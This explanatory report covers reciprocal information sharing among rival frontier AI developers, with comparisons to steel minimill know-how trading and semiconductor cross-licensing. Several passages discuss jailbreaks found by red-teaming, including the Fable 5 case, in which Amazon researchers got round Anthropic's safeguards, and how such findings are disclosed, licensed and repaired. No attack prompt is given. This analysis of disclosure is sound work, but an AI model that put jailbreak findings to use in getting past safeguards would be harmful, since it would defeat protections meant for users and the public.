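# Reciprocal information sharing between rival AI developers under intellectual property protection

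## What rivals exchange and what protects it

In reciprocal information sharing, competing firms give each other information that they withhold from outsiders, and each expects something in return. Steel mills, chip makers and drug companies have done it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have had a written agreement for it since March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the agreement in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Some of the information that such firms could usefully exchange is also worth money to whoever holds it alone, and intellectual property law only partly protects it.

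Suppose testers at one developer find a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it gives answers its safeguards should block. The prompt doesn't depend on anything specific to their model, so it probably works on rivals' models too. The developer can fix its own product and keep quiet, which leaves rivals' customers exposed and gives it a small edge until someone else finds the problem. It can tell rivals privately, but must then decide whether they may pass the prompt on or use it for anything besides repairs. It can also publish the jailbreak, which informs developers and attackers at the same time, or report it to the government. Firms sometimes combine these options. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other member firms.

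A case from June 2026 went less smoothly. Researchers at Amazon, also one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round the safeguards of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury secretary (this part rests on two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon). A day later the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 offline for everyone. The controls stayed until June 30 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It is unclear whether Jassy expected anything like this. Anthropic regarded the flaw as minor, and its relations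 with the administration were already bad, but who heard about the flaw clearly had a large effect on the outcome.

### What a developer holds

Late in 2026 OpenAI agreed to open its internal systems to four outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see model checkpoints (saved copies of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. None of the four competes with OpenAI. A competitor would want nearly everything on that list, but reciprocal sharing normally covers little of it.

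| What a developer holds | What a rival could do with it | Does reciprocal sharing normally cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Run or copy the model outright | No |
| Training methods and source code | Build a better model for less money | No, apart from some safety practices |
| Test sets | Test its own models, or train on the answers and spoil the test | Sometimes, for dangerous uses |
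| Evaluation results | Learn what the model can do and where it is weak | Yes, for dangerous capabilities |
| Known attacks | Repair its own model, or attack the giver's | Yes |
| Incident records | Avoid the same failure, or use it against the giver | In part |

The last column follows the Forum's agreement, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and what it calls "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. The Forum was describing its own work and gave no numbers. The agreement has no separate category for incident records, so it covers an incident only to the extent that the incident reveals a vulnerability,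 threat or capability of concern.

A firm has much more to lose by sharing model weights with a rival than by sharing attacks. Part of an item's worth to a firm is its exclusivity value, the extra profit the firm earns only while the other firm lacks the item. This value is enormous for weights but small for a jailbreak the firm has already repaired. An exchange benefits both firms only if each receives more than the exclusivity value it gives up (the gain condition). In *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI made the related argument that firms cooperate more readily on safety precautions when refusing to cooperate brings them little advantage and when one firm's failure would damage trust in the whole industry.

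### Why information is awkward to trade

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained most of the difficulty in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Six companies can use the same description of an attack at once, and the firm that found it still has it. Because copying costs almost nothing, Arrow pointed out, any single buyer can reproduce the information and destroy the seller's monopoly. On his analysis, once a finding exists, it is best for society to give it to everyone free of charge, though he was not thinking of findings that help attackers. But free distribution gives no firm a reason to pay for the next finding.

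A firm also cannot take back information it has shared. If it falls out with a rival, it can collect any equipment it lent, but the engineers who read its attack report will still know what was in it.

Trading information also runs into the disclosure paradox. In Arrow's words, "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has it without giving anything in return. If developer A offers developer B a serious jailbreak that works on B's model and wants something equally good in exchange, B cannot tell whether the jailbreak is serious, new or even functional until A reveals the prompt. After that, B no longer needs to give anything. Arrow thought that a buyer in this position may rely on what similar information has been worth in the past. This gives a firm with an unusually good finding a reason to hold it back.

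A seller can sometimes partly avoid the paradox by showing a sample. A could show B the forbidden answer that B's model gave and withhold the prompt that produced it. That would prove the attack works, but it may also give away the prompt, since B might find it in its own logs.

Reciprocity also helps because firms that swap findings for years don't need to set a price for each one, and they learn how good each other's contributions tend to be. But it is vulnerable to free riding, where a firm takes what others share and gives little back. Other firms can't easily tell a free rider from a firm that has found nothing recently.

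Arrow saw that the paradox would disappear if the seller could keep enforceable rights over how others use the information. He doubted that any amount of law could fully secure such rights, and the methods firms use to protect information support his doubt fairly well.

### The legal devices

Trade secret law is the starting point for protecting information a firm wants to keep quiet, because a patent requires the inventor to publish. In the United States, the federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), has two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret (the reasonable-steps test). The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Until 2016, the second condition referred to "the public" instead of those other people.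 The change matters in a small industry because, if all the frontier developers know about an attack, a court might well decide that it is no longer a trade secret, even though the public has never heard of it.

Incident records fit the definition of a trade secret poorly. A developer fears that a leaked incident report will cause embarrassment or a lawsuit, and avoiding those harms may not count as economic value derived from secrecy. A developer that shares these records would probably have to rely more on contracts to protect them.

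A firm that gives a competitor a secret without any terms will struggle to show that it took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A confidentiality agreement addresses this by obliging the receiver not to pass the information on. Under the U.S. Code, a person misappropriates a trade secret by disclosing or using it without consent after acquiring it under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. The agreement creates that duty, so breaching it can violate the statute as well as the contract.

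Confidentiality can also stop information from reaching people who need it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave around 50 organisations restricted access to its Mythos model so that they could look for flaws in software. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that participants at first had to keep their findings confidential. Critics said that this left smaller organisations exposed. Anthropic then relaxed the terms, and partners may now tell other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, an Anthropic spokeswoman said that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality. That is plausible, since companies have their own reasons for not publicising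 flaws in their software. Outside researchers face similar restrictions. Where AI companies run programmes for reporting jailbreaks at all, the terms almost always bar the finder indefinitely from telling other developers or governments, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

A company that shares information with a rival wants more than secrecy, because the rival could keep the information secret and still build a product with it. A written licence gives the consent that the statute refers to and limits who may use the information, for how long, and for what. The most important limit is the use restriction, which confines the receiver to listed purposes. In the Forum's agreement, every listed purpose concerns safety or security. Narrow terms also help with competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that lawyers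 advise rivals to limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information.

Information that people remember is the hardest to protect by contract. American courts have struggled with this since their earliest trade secret cases, most of which involved employees who had changed jobs. In *Can't Get It out of My Head*, Murphy (2023) criticises the early courts for asking whether remembered information was a trade secret rather than whether its use was wrongful. Today, under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets if they meet the ordinary test.

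Firms often agree to a residuals clause, which lets the receiver use general information that its staff retain in their "unaided memory", whatever the rest of the agreement provides. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2017) gives the usual argument for it, that people cannot separate what they learned from one business partner from what they already knew or were developing themselves. How much the giver loses depends on the wording. Minnesota CLE, which trains lawyers, reproduces one clause that covers only general ideas, know-how and techniques in data processing and programming, and another, probably too broad for most uses, that covers all remembered "information". Venable (2018) prints a version under which the receiver may also assign the same staff to any project and owes no royalties for what they produce. Farrer & Co's *Remember, remember* advises givers to strike such clauses out if they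 can, and otherwise to exclude notes and deliberate memorising. The advice seems sound for AI developers, because the idea behind a jailbreak often fits in one sentence, and a broad residuals clause would let anyone who had read that sentence use the idea for any purpose.

### What the law does not stop

The U.S. Code expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. Security findings are especially open to independent discovery because models from different companies often behave alike. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration of a software exploit that Amazon had obtained from Fable 5. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken with the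 technical staff involved, likewise said that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. These statements suggest that whatever Amazon's method unlocked had little exclusivity value, though they don't establish that its way of getting round the safeguards works on other companies' models.

It is harder to protect against a rival quietly using shared information for purposes outside the agreement. Suppose a rival's researchers read a report on an attack, and some months later their model resists the attack and has also become better at following instructions. The firm that shared the report cannot see the training data, so it cannot tell whether the report went into a safety filter, as agreed, or into the general training of the next product. Arrow expected productive use to reveal information at least in part, but a model that customers reach over the internet reveals less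 than a product they can take apart. The law firm Steptoe's *Total Recall* recommends that companies keep records of where their work came from, so that they can show they developed it properly. Because the receiver keeps these records, they are much more useful for clearing an honest receiver than for helping a suspicious giver detect misuse.

### Sharing, publication, reporting and response

Publishing a finding makes it available to everyone, including free riders and attackers, and ends its protection as a trade secret. Developers can share a finding privately before they publish it. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a process for developers to disclose risks and remedies to each other early on, which Anthropic said it was piloting with other laboratories. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch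 before publishing full technical details of flaws in other people's software. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told legislators that the Forum both publishes on its website and maintains a private channel (Meserole, 2026).

Under mandatory reporting, a firm notifies a designated authority because an event has met a legal threshold, and it has no claim to anything in return. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for keeping such reporting separate from information sharing, because firms will say less in an exchange if taking part can trigger a duty to report. The Forum would prefer firms to disclose near misses through voluntary channels. It speaks for companies that would have to do the reporting, so one would expect it to favour narrow duties, but its point about incentives holds regardless.

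Incident response means containing an event and repairing the damage while the event is still going on. The developer's technical, legal and security staff usually lead it, and they may quickly tell outsiders a great deal because they need help.

The Fable 5 affair involved several of these within days. Amazon's notice to Anthropic was private disclosure, with no sign of anything given in return. Jassy's calls were an informal tip to the government. Anthropic responded by training a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. There was no agreed scale for how serious the flaw was, and Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it applies to, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily someone could find it. Such a scale might ease the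 disclosure paradox a little, because a firm could state a score before revealing the prompt, though the other side would still have to trust that score.

Any exchange between rivals therefore raises four questions: what each side gives and gets, what the giver loses by sharing, how the receiver can check what it receives, and what protects the giver afterwards. The answers are fairly encouraging for a jailbreak that probably works on everyone's models. The giver loses a short head start, the receiver can try the prompt on its own model within minutes, and a use restriction gives the giver some protection afterwards. An incident record is harder to exchange because it may damage the giver's reputation, and the logs that would show whether the account is complete are on the giver's own servers.

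## Steel minimills: when trading know-how pays both sides

A steel minimill melts scrap in an electric furnace and rolls the steel into bars, rods and other shapes. In the mid-1980s about 40 American companies ran around 60 of these plants, and many of them competed for the same customers. Their engineers still helped each other. An engineer with a stubborn problem would phone someone he had met at a conference and ask how that person's firm had dealt with it, even though the firm might well be a direct rival. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) calls this informal know-how trading. The sharing was reciprocal, since the engineers expected favours back and excluded outsiders. They did this without contracts, so the case shows how far incentives alone can support an exchange.

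### Ten firms that traded and one that didn't

Von Hippel interviewed managers at eleven firms, mostly by telephone. He chose the four largest minimill companies and six others at random, then added Quanex, a Houston company, after some interviewees told him it behaved differently. All of the first ten firms reported that they routinely traded process know-how they considered proprietary, sometimes with rivals. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers free of charge, or sent their own people to help it set up unfamiliar equipment.

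The know-how was valuable. In 1981, American minimills spent about $284 to make a ton of wire rod, including $60 for labour and $45 for energy, and every mill wanted to cut both. Most improvements were small, such as the flatter furnace roof that one firm was testing in the hope of loading the furnace faster. But another firm had worked out how to roll a shape that no other minimill could produce, and it earned an extra $140 a ton for several years. Its production staff then explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the firm's sales department.

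Some of what firms shared may have been hard to keep secret anyway, because suppliers who came to repair equipment noticed changes to it and spread the news, and customers asked for plant tours. But managers evidently could hold things back. One firm that was otherwise open kept its rolling method secret for years, and Quanex let no visitors in at all. Managers described what they did share as a trade. At Bayou Steel, the amount shared "depends on what the other guy knows". People tried to keep a rough balance, but nobody kept accounts or insisted on getting something back at once.

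Quanex gave two reasons for not trading know-how. It thought it had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some of them disagreed. It also made specialty steels, so it regarded other specialty producers as its real competitors, and it said secrecy was normal among them.

Von Hippel could check who had invented what by asking several firms, but he had to rely on their word for who had told what to whom. All ten of the firms he chose without regard to whether they traded know-how did trade it, and they gave similar accounts independently. That is more informative than the overall count of ten out of eleven, which is not a rate of trading because he picked the eleventh firm for being unusual.

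### What each side gains and gives up

Von Hippel explained the trading with a simple model in which two firms each have one item of know-how that the other lacks. An item is worth R + ΔR to the firm that has it while its partner doesn't know it. R, the shared value, is what the item is still worth to that firm once both firms have it. ΔR, the exclusivity value, is what the firm loses by telling its partner. Suppose a mill finds a way to use less electricity. The saving on its own electricity bill belongs to R, because it lasts even if other mills learn the method. If the method also lets the mill take customers from a neighbour, the profit on those customers belongs to ΔR, because it would vanish if the neighbour learned the method.

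When both firms share, each has two items that the other also has, worth 2R. When neither shares, each has exclusive use of its own item, worth R + ΔR. A firm that takes without giving does best, with 2R + ΔR, because it keeps its own item exclusive and gains R from its partner's. The partner that gave without receiving is left with R. The table shows these payoffs for two sets of illustrative numbers, which don't come from von Hippel.

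| What happens | Payoff to the firm | R = 10, ΔR = 4 | R = 10, ΔR = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It takes without giving | t = 2R + ΔR | 24 | 32 |
| Both share | r = 2R | 20 | 20 |
| Neither shares | p = R + ΔR | 14 | 22 |
| It gives without getting | s = R | 10 | 10 |

With an exclusivity value of 4, each firm gets 20 if both share and 14 if neither does, so both gain from sharing. With an exclusivity value of 12, each still gets 20 if both share but gets 22 if neither does, so both are better off keeping their know-how secret. Sharing is better for both only if R is larger than ΔR, because only then is 2R larger than R + ΔR. This is the simplest version of the gain condition, and it assumes that the two items are equally valuable. Firms whose items differ in value also need a way to settle the difference.

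When R is larger than ΔR, the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players gain by cooperating although each could gain more by cheating. The payoffs must satisfy t > r > p > s, as 24, 20, 14 and 10 do. Steady cooperation must also beat taking turns at exploiting each other, so 2r must exceed t + s, and here 40 exceeds 34. Both conditions reduce to R > ΔR, and both fail when ΔR is 12.

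Von Hippel thought most know-how meets the gain condition, because firms can do without it and competent engineers could work it out for themselves. He describes a manufacturer of waferboard, a wood product similar to plywood, whose production machine kept jamming. Competitors had found that controlling the moisture in the wood solved the problem, and they told the manufacturer when it asked. Without their help, it could have kept stopping to clear the machine until its own engineers found the solution, so the competitors gave up very little by telling it. Refusing would have been rather like refusing to share spare parts with a rival that uses the same machine, which causes everyone more downtime and gives nobody a lasting advantage.

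The rolling method, by contrast, plainly had a large exclusivity value at $140 a ton, so under the model the production staff should have kept it secret. Informal trading leaves such decisions to individual engineers, who can judge technical value well but may not know what the sales department knows.

The evidence from other industries is thinner. Gas and electricity utilities, which serve separate regions and so have no exclusivity value to lose, shared know-how extensively. Pilot interviews by von Hippel and his students suggested that trading was common in aerospace and waferboard but rare or absent among producers of powdered metals and of klenow, an enzyme. This pattern fits the model but isn't a real test of it, because they measured neither R nor ΔR in these industries.

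*Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (von Hippel, 1986), an earlier version of the work, reports that some large and innovative companies, such as IBM in computers and Kraft in cheese, seemed to suppress trading by their employees, while smaller producers of the same goods were less strict. The large companies may have felt that they already had all the know-how they needed. They may also have been protecting a lead. A firm with 11 items of know-how is 10% ahead of rivals with 10, but if every firm gains 10 more items through fair exchanges, the lead shrinks to 5% (21 to 20). A frontier AI developer well ahead of its rivals has the same reason to be reluctant, even when every exchange looks fair. The best-equipped minimills did trade, but they picked partners who were equally well equipped.

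### Why the gain condition is not enough

Suppose two firms will deal with each other only once, with R at 10 and ΔR at 4. If the partner shares, a firm gets 24 by holding back and 20 by sharing. If the partner holds back, the firm gets 14 by holding back and 10 by sharing. Holding back yields 4 more in either case, and the difference always equals ΔR. Both firms therefore hold back and get 14 each, though each would get 20 if both shared. The gain condition is necessary for sharing, but it isn't sufficient when the firms deal only once.

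Repeated trading can solve the problem, because a firm can refuse to share tomorrow if its partner cheats today. Von Hippel concluded that trading usually pays best in the long run if R exceeds ΔR, but he didn't work out how much the firms must value future payoffs for this to hold. The calculation below uses his payoffs but isn't part of his analysis.

Let w be the weight that a firm puts on the next round compared with the present one. It covers both impatience and doubt about whether there will be a next round. A firm that thinks another exchange is 80% likely, and that values a future dollar at 90 cents, has a weight of 0.72. Suppose also that each firm shares until its partner fails to, and then never shares with that partner again. By cheating, a firm gains ΔR now. In every later round it gets R + ΔR where it would have had 2R, so it loses R − ΔR each time. The later rounds have a combined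 weight of w + w² + w³ and so on, which adds up to w/(1 − w). Sharing is at least as good as cheating if

ΔR ≤ (R − ΔR) × w/(1 − w),

and this simplifies to

w ≥ ΔR/R.

In the example, a firm that cheats gains 4 once and loses 6 in every later round, so the firms can sustain the exchange if the weight w is at least 0.4. The threshold is the same under a more forgiving rule, where the partner holds back for only one round while the cheating firm makes amends by sharing. The cheating firm then gains 4 now and receives 10 instead of 20 in the next round, so sharing is worthwhile if 10w is at least 4.

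The requirement becomes much stricter as exclusivity value grows. When ΔR is 1, firms that care very little about the future can keep an exchange going. When ΔR is 9, they must give the next round a weight of 0.9, and almost any doubt about that round will stop them. If ΔR exceeds R, the weight would have to exceed one, so firms would have to care more about the next round than about this one.

The calculation also assumes that each firm notices cheating before the next round. If it takes two rounds to notice, the cheat collects the extra 4 twice, and the required weight rises to the square root of ΔR/R, or about 0.63. If it takes three, the weight is about 0.74. Verifiability therefore affects whether firms can sustain even a mutually beneficial exchange. The steel engineers could detect cheating quickly. They answered specific questions, so a refusal was obvious, and as von Hippel points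 out, the person asking could soon judge the advice because he would try it at once. A firm that is supposed to volunteer whatever it finds can hold back for much longer before anyone suspects it.

### Contests and last rounds

An exchange that works in ordinary times can break down because the exclusivity value rises or because the future matters less. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely with colleagues at rival firms. When an important government contract was coming up, they stopped trading anything that might affect who won it. After the award, they resumed trading the same know-how.

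He attributes this to a temporary rise in the value of exclusivity. Ordinarily, a rival can solve the problem itself, so an engineer gains little by withholding the solution. Shortly before a bid, the rival no longer has time, and exclusive possession might decide the contract. In the example, ΔR would jump from 4 to 12 for a few weeks, then fall back. Oil geologists gave a similar account in von Hippel's earlier paper. They often swapped geological data, but stopped when an auction of drilling leases for the land in question was only weeks away. A company can normally hire a contractor to collect such data within a few weeks, but that is too slow just before an auction.

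A known last round also undermines exchange. If both firms know they will never deal with each other again, the weight on the next round is zero and neither fears retaliation, so both hold back. Since nobody will share in the last round whatever happens, sharing in the second-to-last round earns no reward, and both firms hold back then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so in theory a known end date prevents exchange from ever starting. An uncertain end does less damage. With ΔR/R at 0.4, two patient firms can keep sharing while they think another round is 90% likely, but they will stop if a planned merger or closure lowers the chance to 30%.

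People seldom reason backward from a known last round all the way to the first move. *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information* (Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung, 2019) cites earlier experiments on the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to continue, which increases what they can earn, or to stop and take the larger share. In theory, the first player should stop immediately if the last round is fixed, but this happened in only 0.7% to 3.9% of games. A known end date probably reduces cooperation mainly in the later rounds, when the end is close enough for people to think about it.

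The aerospace engineers seem to have stopped trading because the contest temporarily raised the value of exclusivity, rather than because they were near a last round. An engineer who cared only about the contract might have seen the award as a last round, but trading resumed afterwards, which would have been unlikely if the relationships were ending. This explanation is also more hopeful, because firms can wait out a contest. An AI developer about to launch a model is in much the same position as the aerospace bidders, so it will probably share least in the weeks before the launch.

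### What made managers say yes or no

Eleven interviews can show that trading took place, but they reveal little about how managers decided. In *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, Schrader (1990) tested many economists' assumption that employees who talked to rivals were simply leaking their employers' secrets. In August 1987 he sent a questionnaire to 477 technical managers in the American specialty steel and minimill industry and got 294 usable replies, about two-thirds of the people he reached. In the previous year, 85% of the respondents had received a request for technical information from someone at another steel firm, and 83% had provided some. As sources of technical information, they rated only colleagues inside their own firm clearly above colleagues at other firms.

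The survey's best feature is that it compares requests managers granted with requests they refused. People describe their typical behaviour poorly and tend to rationalise their decisions afterwards, so Schrader asked each manager about one particular event. Half the managers described the last request they had granted, and the other half described the last one they had refused. Both groups answered the same questions, such as how long they had known the person asking and whether he could easily have found the answer elsewhere. This produced 119 granted requests and 85 refused ones. Schrader then used a statistical method called a probit model to estimate how each factor changed the likelihood that a manager would grant a request.

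| Factor | Effect on the likelihood that the manager gave the information |
| --- | --- |
| Giving would make the other person more willing to help later | Higher (the strongest factor) |
| The other person and his firm were technically strong | Higher |
| The other person could get the information elsewhere | Higher |
| The two firms competed directly | Lower |
| The information was important to the giver's own firm | Lower |
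| The information concerned matters on which steel firms compete little, such as maintenance | Higher, but only clear once Schrader had estimated some missing answers |
| The information was important to the person asking | No clear effect |
| The two people were friends or useful contacts | No clear effect |

Most of this fits von Hippel's model. The managers shared information more readily when they could hope for something useful in return and when keeping it exclusive was worth little to their firm. In 73% of the granted requests, they thought sharing had improved their chances of getting help from the same person. Among those who had refused, only 32% thought refusing had reduced their chances. The result for friendship is more surprising. Schrader suggests that friendship may determine whom an engineer feels able to ask but have little influence on the answer.

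In about 29% of the transfers, the information probably went to a competitor. Schrader inferred this from whether the two firms sold similar products to the same kinds of customer, because people had been less willing to answer a direct question in trials of the questionnaire. Managers helped competitors partly because sharing some kinds of information did a firm almost no harm. Steel firms competed heavily on quality, so a method for avoiding flaws in rolled steel could help a rival win orders. But advice on lubricating bearings would only save the rival money, and because steel prices didn't follow costs closely, the rival would probably keep the saving rather than cut its prices.

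Firms also have less reason to keep know-how secret when rivals can get it from another source. One manager told competitors about new heat-resistant bricks that made his furnace lining last longer, because he expected the brick manufacturer to tell them anyway. The information would soon have lost its exclusivity value even if he had kept quiet, and by speaking first he at least earned a favour.

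Before the survey, Schrader interviewed 44 people in the industry, and their accounts help explain how the trading worked without contracts. By custom, someone who received information didn't pass it to a third firm, but could tell that firm whom to ask. This partly replaced a confidentiality agreement and let the original source decide each time whether to share. News of uncooperative behaviour also spread quickly, so an engineer who failed to return a favour could lose several contacts at once. Both safeguards depended on people knowing each other, and neither allowed a firm to recover damages from a former partner.

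The survey is limited because managers were reporting on themselves, and some may have wanted to look more loyal to their employers than they were. Schrader also studied a single industry, where progress came in small steps. Between 1975 and 1985, the average time that minimills needed to melt a batch of steel fell by 70% without any change in the basic technology. His results are therefore weak evidence about how firms would treat a single discovery that could transform a firm's position. Managers at firms that traded know-how rated their employers' economic performance higher, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale against 4.7 at firms that didn't. But the same managers reported both the trading and the performance, and a successful firm has more to offer its partners to begin with.

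*Gaining advantage by 'leaking' information* (Schrader, 1995) later covered German as well as American steel firms. Managers in both countries tended to follow the rules that make trading know-how beneficial, though the Americans seemed to trade more efficiently. This makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to the United States, but both studies cover only steel.

### Choosing partners and keeping the exchange honest

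The economist Anne Carter (1989), in *Knowhow trading as economic exchange*, describes know-how traders as long-term partners who have chosen each other and who barter knowledge that one of them already has. She expected traders to favour partners who could offer the most useful information in return, and Schrader's survey supports this. Trading in pairs also limits how much of its advantage a firm loses. A mill that tells one competitor about a better roller keeps its advantage over the others, provided that the competitor doesn't pass the information on.

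Firms with little to offer do badly under this arrangement, because strong firms have no reason to choose them. The ten minimills that traded didn't all trade with each other. This exclusion is probably harmless when firms are trading production tricks, and it even gives weak firms a reason to do more research. Trading is a worse way to distribute a warning, since the firms that nobody wants as partners may need the warning most.

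Long partnerships encourage honesty mainly through the threat of retaliation, which is weak when a false or useless answer takes a long time to expose. In 2008, the economist Jeremy Stein published a model that describes another reason for competitors to be honest. In the version that Ganglmair and colleagues tested, two competitors take turns improving an idea, and each can make the next improvement only if the other has told it about the last one. A firm that keeps an improvement to itself gains a temporary lead, but the exchange then ends even without retaliation, and the firm loses whatever its competitor would have added.

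When the two firms are equally able, the condition for continuing is

p × β ≥ θ.

Here p is the chance that a firm can add the next improvement, β is the value of each improvement as a fraction of the one before, and θ is the fraction of customers for whom the two firms compete. If p is 0.5 and β is 0.9, their product is 0.45, so honest exchange can continue as long as the firms compete for no more than 45% of their customers. This result depends on the firms needing each other's ideas. If each could find its next idea without hearing the previous one, a firm could lie and get ahead of its competitor without losing anything. Because lies are discovered only after the conversation ends, honest exchange could then never last.

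The same reasoning suggests that rough ideas can spread through an industry, while well-developed ones, which are the most valuable, stay in small groups. To bring in a third firm, one of the original two has to share the whole idea, including every improvement so far, for the chance of getting a little more back. With β at 0.95, p at 0.5 and θ at 0.1, firms will do this only if the idea has gone through six steps or fewer.

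To see whether people behave like this, Ganglmair and colleagues had 100 students play fund managers who could share or conceal investment ideas. When both players had a 90% chance of coming up with the next idea, the first player shared in 89% of games. The figure fell to 59% when the chance was 50%, which made sharing only just worthwhile in theory, given the game's other settings. Players also shared more when they expected the other player to share, and this mattered more than the other player's ability to produce ideas. Students playing for about $19 each are a weak guide to what companies will do, but the result suggests that a firm hoping to start an exchange should try at least as hard to show that it will reciprocate as to show how much it knows.

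Advice between steelmakers mostly didn't build up in this way, since an engineer who had fixed his furnace had nothing more to send back. Work on jailbreaks might fit the model better, because one developer's fix can show another where to look for the next weakness. A report on a single past incident seems closer to the steel case.

### When rivals' knowledge helps the holder

Von Hippel briefly suggests that a firm can sometimes gain when its rivals know what it knows. He mentions technical standards, which can enlarge the market for everyone, and information on safety hazards, such as the dioxin data that chemical companies gave each other. He offers no data to support this, but his earlier paper describes such know-how as having negative competitive value, which means ΔR is below zero in the model.

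If R is 10 and ΔR is −3, a firm gets 20 when both share and 17 when it takes without giving. If its partner withholds, the firm gets 10 by sharing and 7 by withholding too. Sharing is the better choice whatever the partner does, even in a single round or the last one, so the firm has reason to share without trust or the threat of retaliation.

ΔR is likely to be negative in the situation OpenAI described in 2019, where one firm's failure damages trust in the whole industry. Whether one firm's accident harms the others depends on the industry. Reporting an accident can also hurt the firm that had it, possibly enough to make ΔR positive again.

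## Semiconductor cross-licences: settling differences in value

The steel engineers kept only a rough balance of favours, which was enough for small exchanges such as tips about furnace bricks. Chip makers trade rights worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so they put a figure on the difference in value between what each side provides. They usually trade through a cross-licence, in which two companies let each other use their patented inventions. A portfolio cross-licence covers all of a company's patents in some field, often including patents it hasn't applied for yet. The agreement that Qualcomm (2000) announced with Texas Instruments (TI) in December 2000 covered all patents either company would file up to the end of 2005.

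A cross-licence mainly gives permission to use patented inventions. The other company could already read the patents, and it may have been using the inventions for years without realising that someone owned them. It gains the freedom to carry on without a lawsuit (the shared value, R), and the owner gives up the power to exclude that particular rival (the exclusivity value, ΔR).

### Why chip makers license everything at once

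*The patent paradox revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) reports that a single memory or logic chip can contain hundreds or even thousands of patentable technologies, which may belong to suppliers, rivals or lone inventors. Checking them one at a time is impractical. In *Texas Instruments v. Hyundai Electronics Industries* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas found that comparing one product with one patent could take several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Texas Instruments had more than 4,000 patents at the time. At $20,000 a comparison, checking one Hyundai chip against all of them would have cost more than $80 million.

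Patent portfolios were once smaller. In surveys from 1983 and 1994, research managers at chip companies rated patents among the least effective ways to profit from an invention, because products went out of date so fast. Yet between 1982 and 1992 the industry's patenting rate doubled, from about 0.3 to 0.6 patents per million dollars of research spending. To find out why, Hall and Ziedonis interviewed managers at seven companies in 1998, then analysed data on 95 companies.

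The managers said that owners of expensive factories had become afraid of being shut down. A specialised appeals court, set up in 1982, had made patents easier to enforce. In 1986 Polaroid's patent suit forced Kodak out of the instant-camera business, and Kodak later had to pay almost $1 billion in damages. Around the same time TI won a series of patent suits and raised its royalties. The cost of a new chip factory rose from about $100 million in the early 1980s to over $1 billion by the mid-1990s, and its useful life fell by half. Companies with such factories wanted patents of their own to bargain with. One had owned 30 patents in 1990 and later filed over 300 applications in a single year. Another planned to file 1,000 applications a year by 2000 on a fairly steady research budget, because its engineers had many inventions they had never bothered to patent.

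The larger dataset supports this explanation, since companies that invested heavily in factories were responsible for most of the increase. The dataset leaves out IBM, Motorola and the big Asian manufacturers, though, because their accounts don't report chip research separately.

### How Texas Instruments and Hyundai agreed a price

*Managing Intellectual Capital* (Grindley and Teece, 2003) traces cross-licensing from AT&T and IBM to Texas Instruments (TI), which set royalties through a "proud list" valuation process. *Patent Litigation in the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (Ziedonis, 2003) notes that detailed accounts of negotiations are rare because most companies treat the negotiations as highly confidential. The talks between TI and Hyundai became public only because the two companies went to court.

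Hyundai wanted a ten-year worldwide licence to all of TI's patents, covering all Hyundai products. TI offered the terms Samsung had just accepted. Hyundai refused and asked TI to show first that the patents were worth something to Hyundai. TI chose a very small number of patents to represent the whole portfolio and spent months demonstrating their value. Sampling was the only practical method, but an owner picks its best patents, so a licensee should assume the rest are weaker.

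TI then asked for 9% of Hyundai's sales of DRAMs (the standard memory chips in computers) in the United States and 3% in Japan, the two countries where most DRAMs were first sold. A payment based on a percentage of sales adjusts if the buyer grows, but it requires someone to trace chips that enter a country inside other companies' products, which the court called virtually impossible. Hyundai refused to discuss a percentage and insisted on a fixed sum. In September 1992 TI sued, relying on two patents that it thought would be hard to design around, but the Japanese company NEC managed to do so.

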